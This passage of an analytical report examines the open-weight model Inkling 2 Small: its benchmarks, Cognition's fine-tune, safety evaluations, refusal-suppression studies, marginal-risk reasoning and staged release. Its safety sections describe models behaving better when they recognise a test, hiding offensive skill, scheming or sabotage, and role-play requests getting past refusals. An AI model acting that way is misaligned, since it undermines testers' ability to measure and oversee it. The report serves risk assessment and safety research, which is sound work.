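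A small team can share a machine. The four DGX Sparks running the official file produced a total of 121 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous requests, four times their speed with a single request. But each of the 16 users would get fewer than eight tokens per second.

The two-machine setup is the cheapest way in the table to fit the model in memory, but its quality is the least certain. Thinking Machines Lab trained the model for rounding to four bits, but this setup rounds it to 2.55. RigBase records speed but not accuracy, so its table doesn't show how many more mistakes the smaller file makes. RigBase also warns that results with different compression and software aren't directly comparable. The table includes results only from people who got the model working, not from those who tried and gave up.

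### The Fledge-Alpha trial

Thinking Machines Lab offered early checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) on OpenCode as Fledge-Alpha, but it has said very little about what it learned from doing so. Its announcement doesn't include the number of users, any ratings or examples of what the lab changed as a result.

The company says that Inkling 2 Small is easier to use in agent harnesses than the first Inkling and considers changes more carefully. A trial on OpenCode is a sensible way to test this, because real users give vague instructions, change their minds halfway through and work on projects whose tests were already failing, and most benchmarks include little of this. But the company doesn't connect these claims to the trial, so they are still only the developer's own account of its model.

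Anonymity helps such a trial because users can't favour or punish a company they can't identify, but it also affects who takes part. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a different anonymous model, Ox Alpha, which appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter in August. It was free, and its provider kept every prompt. A developer with a hobby project might accept those terms, but a bank's programmers probably couldn't. A trial like that therefore collects plenty of evidence about hobby projects but very little about large, confidential codebases. It is unconfirmed whether Fledge-Alpha had similar terms.

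A free trial also changes what people tolerate. Users may be happy with a model that succeeds on the third attempt until they have to pay for every token. Fledge-Alpha was unfinished, so faults that annoyed its users may have disappeared by November, and new ones may have appeared.

### Public comments and download figures

People who post about a model are also a skewed sample of those who tried it. Suppose 1,000 developers try Inkling 2 Small and 600 like it. If 2 percent of the satisfied developers and 1 percent of the rest write about it, there will be 12 favourable posts and 4 unfavourable ones. The posts would be 75 percent favourable, although only 60 percent of the developers liked the model. Posts could also understate approval, since angry users sometimes post more.

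Park's token count mostly avoids this problem, because anyone can run the same text through both tokenizers and check the result, whatever Park thinks of the model. The speed measurements can also be checked, although repeating them takes expensive hardware. An opinion that the model "feels" careful is harder to check, and is more useful when the writer includes the task, the harness and the effort setting.

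Download figures are a poor measure of how much the model is used, at least this early. On 13 November, a few days after the weights came out, ModelIndex.ai showed 12 downloads and 128 likes for Inkling 2 Small on Hugging Face. The download count was almost certainly out of date, since five companies were already running the model. For comparison, CloudPrice, another site that tracks model prices, showed 2,971 downloads for Inkling-Small 13 days after its release.

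Even an up-to-date download count would miss most users. One download by Cloudflare could serve thousands of customers, while an automated test system might download the same files every night without anyone using the model. Compressed copies made by other people usually have their own pages and download counts. The number of tokens that hosts process would be a better measure, though it would still leave out use on private machines.

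### Cognition's SWE-2 Flash

The clearest example of what a company can build from an Inkling model is SWE-2 Flash, a coding model from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition released it on 4 November, the day before Inkling 2 Small came out. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) confirms that the company built it on Inkling-Small, which is from the older generation. The two models are the same size.

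Cognition first trained Inkling-Small on a few trillion more tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other material. To choose the mixture, it ran small trials and looked for candidates that reached the same prediction error as a baseline with fewer tokens. It saved the scarcest, highest-quality data for the end. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, and credits most of the improvement in that stage to better and more varied tasks.

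The table compares Cognition's results with those that Thinking Machines Lab published for Inkling 2 Small.

| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 25.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 (Hard) | 56.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% |

SWE-2 Flash has less than half as many parameters as Inkling 2 Small and leads on two of the four tests, though its lead on SWE-Bench Pro is too small to be meaningful on 51 tasks. The two companies' setups may also differ, since Cognition lists 19.3 percent on FrontierCode for the October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Thinking Machines Lab lists 28.5 percent. But different setups can't explain the improvement over Inkling-Small, because Cognition reports both scores and the gains are very large.

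Cognition's table also lists scores of 88.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 86.3 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard part of SWE-Bench Pro. Thinking Machines Lab's own results don't include either score. With both added, Inkling 2 Small would tie for third among the five open-weight models in the lab's comparison, instead of placing second.

SWE-2 Flash is good evidence that the Inkling weights are worth having, but a typical Tinker customer shouldn't expect similar gains. Training on one trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million at Tinker's lowest rate for Inkling 2 Small, and LoRA's small matrices are poorly suited to learning that much new material. Cognition also had to prepare the data, build the tasks and check the scoring programs. A team with similar resources could try the same recipe on Inkling 2 Small, but would probably improve it less, because the newer model has already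 been trained extensively on coding tasks.

Cognition calls SWE-2 Flash "fully American". The companies that developed it are American, but the first Inkling learned partly from the output of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Inkling-Small learned from the first Inkling. Cognition openly uses a Chinese base for its larger models. Its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a model that was made by reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 and scores 41.3 percent on FrontierCode. The model came out on 24 November, too soon after the release of Inkling 2 Small's weights for the choice of Kimi to show what Cognition thinks of Inkling 2 Small.

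Cognition has so far kept its modified version of Inkling-Small private, which the model's Apache 2.0 licence allows. Cognition's extra training raised the model's score on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit software flaws, from 11.3 to 34.8 percent. Cognition says that attackers could use the same skills as defenders, and it plans to share the weights only with trusted companies and research laboratories.

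## Safety tests before the weights were published

Cognition trained Inkling-Small further to build a coding assistant, and the extra training also tripled the model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws. Thinking Machines Lab couldn't have tested that version before publishing the weights in July, because it didn't exist yet. Anyone assessing a downloadable model has to consider both how the released version behaves and what others could turn it into.

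### The public record on Inkling 2 Small

When Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, outside safety testing was still under way. Murati announced the release of the weights about six days later, so the company presumably saw no reason in the results to stop. The testers' names, access and findings are unconfirmed. So is whether anyone ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, in which testers retrain a model to be as dangerous as possible and then measure the result.

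The company's internal misconduct score measures rule-breaking by the model itself. It is a poor guide to how much the model could help someone who wants to cause harm, and the lower hallucination rate doesn't help answer that question either.

Safety testing of the first generation is much more fully documented. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an essay from 31 July, describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study. Each of these methods leaves something different untested.

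| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | How the model responds to a fixed set of prompts and tasks | The developer chooses the tests and can train towards them |
| Outside red-teaming | Failures that the developer missed | Testers who find no failure may have missed one |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | What the model could do after hostile retraining | A later attacker may train it better |

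Safety results from the first generation may not apply to Inkling 2 Small, which has a new tokenizer and a new vision network. Its refusals in other languages and its responses to images therefore need fresh tests. Artificial Analysis also found it far better than its predecessor at working alone in a test of office routines, so it could probably complete more harmful jobs without help too.

### Internal evaluations

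In one set of internal tests, Thinking Machines Lab examined the first generation's abilities in offensive hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The tests covered both what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. A test of knowledge alone can overstate the danger, because a model might recall many textbook facts but be no help to someone whose experiment has failed.

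The company also tested how the models responded to direct requests for harmful content and to attempts to misuse them as agents with tools. A separate evaluation used text, images and audio in 17 languages. It paired each harmful prompt with a similar-looking harmless one, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Thinking Machines Lab found that the two models performed similarly to other open-weight models in all these areas.

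Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes scores on two public safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and FORTRESS. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests. FORTRESS, which Scale AI developed, covers weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. According to *FORTRESS* (2025), human experts wrote its adversarial prompts, which are meant to get past a model's safeguards, and paired each with a benign one. They also wrote four to seven questions for each prompt to judge whether an answer is harmful.

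The table combines results from the model cards of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Higher scores are better in every column. The last column shows how readily a model answers the harmless prompts.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 99.4% | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
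| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.4% | 32.0% | 99.2% |

StrongREJECT hardly separates these models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gets the same score as Inkling on it but scores 42 points lower on the adversarial half of FORTRESS. A developer that published only the StrongREJECT result could make almost any current model look safe. Claude Fable 5 has the best adversarial score, but it also refuses many harmless requests. For an open-weight model, Inkling has a good balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

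Being "in line with other open-weight models" is a loose standard, because those models score from 32 to 86 percent on the same test. Models from one developer can also differ noticeably, as Inkling-Small scores 6.4 points below Inkling. Inkling 2 Small's scores on these benchmarks are unconfirmed.

A bigger problem with applying these scores to downloadable models is that someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A high FORTRESS score means that the model usually declines to help, but it doesn't measure the dangerous knowledge that would remain after such training. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, explains that tests such as WMDP and VCT measure that knowledge, whereas FORTRESS measures how robust a model's safeguards are.

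### Outside red-teaming

Thinking Machines Lab gave four organizations early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's model spec, its written rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking.
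- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The division makes sense because the work requires different skills. A clinician may recognize that a reply is harmful to someone with an eating disorder when a security expert would miss it. Some of the outside testing used long, open-ended conversations because problems such as emotional dependence or encouragement of a user's delusions may appear only after many turns.

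The one known weakness left after testing is that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. Thinking Machines Lab considers this normal for an open-weight model and advises developers to add a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A company running a public chatbot can add one, but someone who wants harmful answers will run the model without it.

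Red-teaming is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get a harmful answer and all of them fail, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3 percent, assuming the attempts are a random sample of what users will try. At that rate, a million attempts could still produce 3,000 successes. Real attempts aren't random, because people share what works, so one success can quickly become many.

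Another difficulty with Apollo Research's tests is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tests it recognizes and 10 percent of all other tasks, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8 percent, less than a third of the rate in ordinary tasks. Apollo measured test awareness separately, which helps testers judge how far to trust the other results.

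For loss of control, the category that includes scheming and sabotage, the company concluded that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities". This is reassuring partly because a weak model can't carry out long plans, including harmful ones. Inkling 2 Small is much better at long tasks, so this is the conclusion least likely to apply to it.

Thinking Machines Lab also published tests of how easily people can monitor Inkling 2 Mini, another second-generation model, whose repeated layers may let it do more reasoning without writing it down. Inkling 2 Small doesn't share that design, so the tests don't settle how easily people can monitor it.

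### Removing the safeguards

To estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards, the company tested what it calls refusal-suppressed variants, which are altered so that they no longer decline harmful requests. When a model refuses a dangerous question, a tester can't tell whether it could have answered.

FAR.AI, one of the four outside testers, has published software for measuring the difference between a safety-trained model and a version with its safeguards removed. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* warns that removing safeguards often takes very little fine-tuning. FAR.AI tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the gap often widened with model size because the larger models knew more.

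A made-up example shows how two models can look equally safe until someone removes their refusals.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct when it complies | 20% | 70% |
| Harmful requests it complies with, as released | 10% | 3% |
| Correct harmful answers, as released | 2% | 2.1% |
| Harmful requests it complies with, refusals removed | 95% | 95% |
| Correct harmful answers, refusals removed | 19% | 66.5% |

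As released, the large model refuses more often, which almost exactly offsets its greater knowledge. Without refusals, it gives more than three times as many correct harmful answers as the small one. If the Llama pattern also holds for Mixture-of-Experts models, which nobody has confirmed, the gap is probably wider for Inkling 2 Small than for Inkling-Small, which has less than half as many parameters.

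The toolkit may also underestimate the gap. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* lists as limitations the toolkit's small datasets and its support for only two ways of removing safeguards.

Suppressing refusals reveals abilities the model already has, but further training can add new ones, as Cognition's did. Cognition had far more data and computing power than most attackers would, but its result shows that testing a model's existing knowledge can miss much of what it could do after more training. Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning study on the first generation was meant to find these worst-case abilities. Neither first-generation model card includes scores from the refusal-suppressed versions or from the CBRN and hacking tests, so the cards give only the company's conclusion.

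The amount of training in such a study also matters, because a developer might spend a week on it, while attackers can work on published weights for years with better data and methods. Testers would like to predict the result of a large training run from a few small ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call for outside research proposals, lists this as an unsolved problem for both gains in dangerous ability and the decay of safeguards.

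### OpenAI's worst-case study

In its July essay, Thinking Machines Lab credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety and cites *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by Wallace and colleagues (2025). Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

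The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in its own safety policy. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study offers more detail than the first-generation Inkling cards, including a description of the training and the names of the comparison models. The real worst case is at least as bad as its results show and could be worse, because they reflect the most that one well-equipped team achieved with the methods of 2025.

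The comparison with o3 is also useful because it ties the decision to a fixed level of danger, which doesn't change when another company publishes a stronger model. Thinking Machines Lab's main conclusion about Inkling isn't tied to a fixed level.

### The standard of marginal risk

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. Safety researchers call this added risk marginal risk. The simplest version assumes that attackers use the most capable model they can download:

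added ability = max(0, m − c)

Here m is the new model's ability in a dangerous field after attackers retrain it, and c is the highest ability they could already get by retraining an existing model. If c is 60 on some scale and m is 55, the release adds nothing to the ability available to attackers. If m is 63, it adds 3 points, and the developer has to decide whether that increase is material.

Both models' scores have to be measured after retraining. Suppose an existing model scores 50 as released and 60 after retraining, and the new model scores 58 after retraining. Comparing 58 with 50 would suggest a serious increase in risk, even though an attacker would do slightly better by retraining the existing model.

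The logic is reasonable, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded, and it denies everyone else the benefits. But a model that is no more capable than its rivals could still help attackers if it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this, calling a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customization or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

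A more serious objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 in some dangerous field, and developers consider any increase of less than 3 points immaterial. If ten releases in a row each add 2 points, every developer can truthfully report no material increase, even though the score has risen from 40 to 60. A fixed limit of 55 would have stopped the eighth release, at 56.

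Open-weight developers also build on each other's work, which strengthens the objection. Thinking Machines Lab trained on examples from Kimi K3, and Cognition trained on Inkling-Small. A release can therefore help other developers build models that raise the baseline again, and comparing the new model with existing ones doesn't measure that effect.

Defenders of the standard can reply that one company's restraint achieves little while others keep publishing. That is a fair point about a single decision, but every developer can make it, including the one whose model crosses a dangerous line. Combining a marginal-risk test with a fixed limit works better, because the test can show that a release changes little today and the limit can prevent a series of small changes from adding up to a large one.

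Thinking Machines Lab has acknowledged that its essay is not a complete release standard. In July, the company said it planned to publish a more detailed framework with evaluations, criteria for access and conditions for stopping. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much added risk it considers material.

### Applying the standard to Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab defended its first release partly by arguing that Inkling and Inkling-Small were not the most capable models. That argument might not seem to apply to Inkling 2 Small, which had the highest Intelligence Index score of any open-weight model from outside China when its weights came out.

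The developer's country does not affect marginal risk, however, because an attacker can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Inkling 2 Small should therefore be compared with every downloadable model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher on the index and beat it on most of the coding tests they shared, so the argument made for the first generation still holds for general ability.

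The case for the release has less room for error here, though, because DeepSeek's lead on the Intelligence Index is only two points and the order could differ in any particular field. Inkling 2 Small beats DeepSeek's model on PostTrainBench, for example, which tests the ability to train other AI models. The index doesn't measure knowledge of pathogens, and it wasn't designed to measure offensive hacking. A convincing case would need a comparison of the two models on those abilities, with refusals removed and after the same amount of hostile training, but no such comparison is confirmed.

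Amazon's Ergo, which very probably scores higher than Inkling 2 Small, came out less than a month after it. A developer who judges a new model by marginal risk can now include both models in the baseline of what attackers already have.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusals are a shallow change in behaviour that leaves what the model learned in pre-training in place. If the pre-training data contained little about biological weapons, the model would know less about them even after someone removed the refusals.

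*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which Thinking Machines Lab also cites, tested this. The researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after pre-training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

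Filtering is the most promising safeguard discussed here for open weights, because an attacker can't switch it off. But the test stopped at 300 million tokens of training. Cognition trained Inkling-Small on a few trillion, thousands of times as many, and nobody has shown that filtering would still work after that much training. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This matters more for Inkling 2 Small than for a simple chatbot, because its training included extensive tool use.

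Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the danger in biology comes from specialized knowledge, which a developer can try to identify and remove. A model that can find and repair flaws in software has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at programming. Thinking Machines Lab similarly warns that dangerous technical knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. It adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the developer removed.

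Thinking Machines Lab says in the Inkling-Small card that it may filter training data for safety among other purposes, but doesn't say that it removed biological or chemical knowledge. Whether it did so for Inkling 2 Small is unconfirmed. If it did, its use of Kimi K3's output could bring back some of that knowledge unless Kimi's developer filtered the same subjects, so Thinking Machines Lab would have to filter that output as well.

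## Hosted access first, weights later: the arguments and the record

Safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour, and attackers can remove most safeguards once they have a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues for widening access in steps, so that it can still correct mistakes found early. The company offered Inkling 2 Small on Tinker for about six days before publishing the weights.

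### The company's case

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab starts from the fact that nobody can take back published weights. For example, someone unconnected with the company runs *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, a copy of the first Inkling's files on Hugging Face, with no restrictions beyond those in the licence. If the company found a serious fault in Inkling and deleted its own page, people could still download the model from the mirror. A company that holds the only copy of a model can watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model.

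The company also argues that safety depends partly on how well prepared everyone else is. Suppose a model is good at finding a flaw in hospital software. Publishing the model would help attackers much less after hospitals have fixed the flaw than before. The company's own example is Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that, according to its developer Anthropic, found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Thinking Machines Lab says it is uncertain whether giving everyone such a model would make society safer, because defenders could use it as well as attackers.

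Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but everyone who gets access could also misuse them. The company names three ways to give people some access without publishing the weights:

- Monitored access, in which people send requests to the company's servers.
- Hosted fine-tuning, in which they can also train the model there.
- Vetting defenders, which means checking who they are before giving them access.

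Each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. The stages also have to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model goes out of date as models improve.

A simple formula shows when waiting is worthwhile:

p × q × H > c × d

Here p is the chance that the model has a fault serious enough to justify holding it back, and q is the chance that the hosted stage reveals the fault and the company acts on it. H is the harm avoided, c is the benefit lost per day of delay, and d is the number of days. Suppose p is 1 percent, H equals 10,000 days of benefit, and d is six. Waiting is then worthwhile if q is above 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and a lower p would require a higher q. If q is zero, no delay is worthwhile, however dangerous the model is.

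### What six days could reveal

Outsiders learned a lot about the model's behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis published its scores on launch day. A day later, Vals AI published a study of the model's written reasoning in 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks. Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 50 of those runs, or 1.9 percent, usually late in a long run that went on to fail. Two runaway runs produced 241 of the 316 uses of the word.

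Swearing is harmless, but testers could use the same method to find reasoning about how to cheat or mislead a user. With 2,655 runs, a tester has a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs, but a less than 3 percent chance if it occurs once in 100,000.

Tinker also let outsiders train the model, which a chat page doesn't allow. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million tokens, and training Inkling 2 Small on that many would cost $450 at Tinker's lower rate. A small research group could therefore have afforded a hostile fine-tuning test while the company could still withdraw the model. It is unconfirmed whether anyone ran such a test or whether Tinker's terms would have allowed it.

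The best argument for Tinker as a first stage is that it lets other people train the model. If the main danger of open weights is what people will train a model to do, this stage produces more relevant evidence than one in which they only talk to it. The company could also block downloads of fine-tuned versions, so that a customer who trained a dangerous one couldn't take it away.

But Murati's announcement came only about four working days after the launch. That is enough time to notice that a model deletes users' files or that a simple trick defeats its refusals, but very little to recruit biologists, design a realistic test and check the results. Evidence on those questions had to come mainly from testing that began before the launch. The outside testers' start date is unconfirmed.

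Some people had already used unfinished versions in the Fledge-Alpha trial, so six days slightly understates how long outsiders had with the model.

### Whether a finding could have stopped the release

On launch day, Thinking Machines Lab said it intended to publish the weights the following week, "after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". The company presumably meant that the results had to be acceptable, although its statement literally required only that the tests be finished. By stating only an intention, it also left itself room to postpone. A fault that required extensive retraining would almost certainly have forced a delay, since the model's main reinforcement learning run had taken nine days.

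Naming a release week in advance still made the release harder to stop, because customers plan around such a promise and a company that misses it has to explain why. Thinking Machines had been more careful with Inkling-Small in July. Willison quotes its promise to release that model's weights "once that work is complete", with no date. Without a date, a tester can ask for another week without making the company miss a public deadline.

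Conditions for stopping would have helped more than a vaguer date. For example, the company could have promised to hold back the weights if a retrained Inkling 2 Small beat a retrained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by more than five points on a test of offensive hacking. If a tester then measured a six-point lead, everyone who saw the result would know that the release should stop. Without a limit set in advance, a company under pressure to launch can decide that six points is acceptable. It is unconfirmed whether the company set any such conditions for Inkling 2 Small, or whether the release framework it promised in July has appeared.

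The company's release history doesn't show how strict its decisions are. It has published all four Inkling models, but a strict process that held back one model in ten would still approve four in a row 66 percent of the time. A single postponement, with the reason published, would be much better evidence that a bad result can change the company's plans.

### GPT-2 and other precedents

The best-known precedent is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in steps while Murati worked there. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the purpose was to notice problems with a weaker version in time to fix them or reconsider the full release.

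OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that its original fears were exaggerated, that the delay had helped, or that criminals had little use for a model of that quality. Nobody can tell which from one case, because nobody knows what would have happened after an immediate release. OpenAI also had less control over the timing by then, because two computer science graduates of Brown University had published a model of the same size in August, which they had trained themselves. *Staged release* identifies only one analysis of the practice, so there is little research behind something so often recommended.

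OpenAI's later history is a warning for supporters of open weights. Axios describes the decision to withhold GPT-2 as an early sign of the company's retreat from fully open releases. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next large language model, only through its own service, and published no further language model weights until gpt-oss in 2025. Hosted access can become permanent if the developer never finds a reason to release the weights. Thinking Machines Lab released its weights within the week it had named.

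*Staged release* also points out that the term has become vaguer since 2019. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by ability, publishing weaker versions first. Thinking Machines Lab staged Inkling 2 Small by access, so outsiders could test the model it was going to publish. This avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 approach, in which a small version may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. But people who downloaded the small GPT-2 could study it however they liked, without the developer watching.

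| Model | First step | Time until the full weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Weights of smaller versions | About nine months |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Tests before release, no hosted stage | None |
| Inkling-Small | Preview | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | Hosted use and fine-tuning | About six days |
| Inkling 2 Mini | None | None |

Inkling-Small's 15-day delay was longer than Inkling 2 Small's, but it is a weaker precedent than it appears in the table. The company was still training the model during that time, so some of the delay was ordinary development. It is unconfirmed whether customers could use the model in the meantime. The company had also published the larger Inkling on the day it previewed Inkling-Small, the reverse of GPT-2's order, so anyone who wanted to misuse an Inkling model already had the larger one.

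If Inkling 2 Small had been available only on Tinker for nine months, the length of GPT-2's delay, it would probably have been obsolete before anyone could download it. Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small were released only 98 days apart, and nine months is almost three times as long.

The release of gpt-oss suggests that publishing evidence may matter more than extending the hosted-only period. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the method in OpenAI's worst-case study. The review covered only two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's safety policy, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. But readers can see what OpenAI was testing for and what an outside group thought of the method. For Inkling 2 Small, even the names of the outside testers are unconfirmed.

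### Objections to starting on Tinker

Some people see no point in staging the release of a model that is hardly more capable than existing ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Staged release* agrees, provided the model has no unpatched vulnerabilities that somewhat broader testing would find. In general ability, Inkling 2 Small is such a model. Defenders could already use DeepSeek's model to prepare for attackers with a model of that strength, so six days of Tinker access did little to prepare anyone.

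The condition about vulnerabilities is a better reason for the delay. A new model can have faults that its rivals lack, and once the weights are published, the developer can fix only its own copy. The commenter supports a brief hosted period to find such faults first. A brief delay has few drawbacks, so even a modest chance of catching a fault justifies it, and obvious faults are most likely to appear in the first few days of public use.

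Offering the model first on Tinker also made commercial sense. TrustList says the price list's separate rate for training shows who the release was aimed at. The investor Tunguz, in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*, had already written that the first Inkling's weights were free but "the customization charges rent". A few days without competitors gives customers time to build their training programs around Tinker, and some will stay when other hosts appear.

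Either safety or revenue could explain why the company held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small but published those of Inkling 2 Mini at once. Mini is much less capable, so releasing it raises fewer safety concerns, and it also puts less hosting revenue at risk because people can run Mini on a laptop, while few can run Small without renting hardware. The short delay is better evidence of motive, because a company trying to protect its revenue would have waited longer before letting other hosts compete. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a future hosted-only stage lasted a long time with no new safety evidence.

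When a lab offers hosted access first, independent researchers have to wait for the weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open-weight models at current levels of ability help safety research outside AI companies. Researchers can fine-tune these models however they like, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine the models' internal calculations. According to the post, this research and greater public awareness of what AI can do should reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which increases that risk.

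A six-day delay matters little to a six-month research project, and researchers could use the first-generation weights in the meantime. The objection would be much stronger if hosted-only stages grew to several months, because outside researchers would always be studying models that companies had already replaced.

Thinking Machines Lab has announced grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. At the lower training rate for Inkling 2 Small, the largest grant would pay for about 33 billion tokens. That is enough to repeat the largest *Deep Ignorance* attack more than 100 times, but only a small fraction of what Cognition used on Inkling-Small. Researchers could therefore use the grants to test what an attacker with a modest budget could do, but not what the best-funded attackers could do. Credits also don't help with research that requires looking inside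 the model, which has to wait for the weights.

The company would need to answer several of its suggested research questions to run its staged release well. One is how far a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data and effort. Another is whether ordinary fine-tuning can remove safeguards by accident. The company also asks whether training can improve defensive skills more than offensive ones. It proposes an experiment in which researchers would train a model to defend systems and then measure both kinds of skill. If the model's score for detecting attacks rose by 12 points and its score for exploiting flaws rose by 5, the training would have favoured defenders. However, an attacker could train the model further, so the difference might not last. The model might also hide its offensive skill during the test.

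### Who decides when to open a model

Thinking Machines Lab says that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open weights are the only way a user can truly own an AI, rather than borrow it on a company's terms. It also acknowledges that open weights make gatekeeping impossible, and that criminals can exploit this.

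During a hosted stage, one company can watch customers, refuse them, and decide when the stage ends. This is a minor concern for six days, but it would be a serious one if the company could extend the stage indefinitely without giving reasons. Publishing the conditions for release would help here too, because customers would know what has to happen before the weights come out and what would stop the release.

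Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to developers judging their own releases because their standards are internal, the baseline keeps moving, and nobody outside has oversight. The article notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of one such release, without comparable evaluations. Perhaps they had also judged their models safe, but the public had no way to check. The objection also applies to Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines Lab hired outside testers, which is better than testing alone, but it chose them and made the final decision itself.

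*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release instead of ideology or precedent. Thinking Machines Lab's policy is close to this in principle. The company used the tiers for Inkling 2 Small, but little of the safety evidence behind its decision to move from one to the next is public. *Beyond the Binary* also observes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. If a developer holds back its weights for longer than that, someone else may already have published an equally capable model.

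Governments have reasons to want weights released more cautiously and reasons to want them sooner. Transformer cites a warning in the UK-led International AI Safety Report that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks. In the United States, the two House committee chairs who called Chinese models a security risk want more American open-weight models to replace them. A six-day hosted-only stage hardly delays those replacements. A stage of several months might give software makers time to fix flaws before attackers had the weights, but American companies would keep building products on Chinese models in the meantime.
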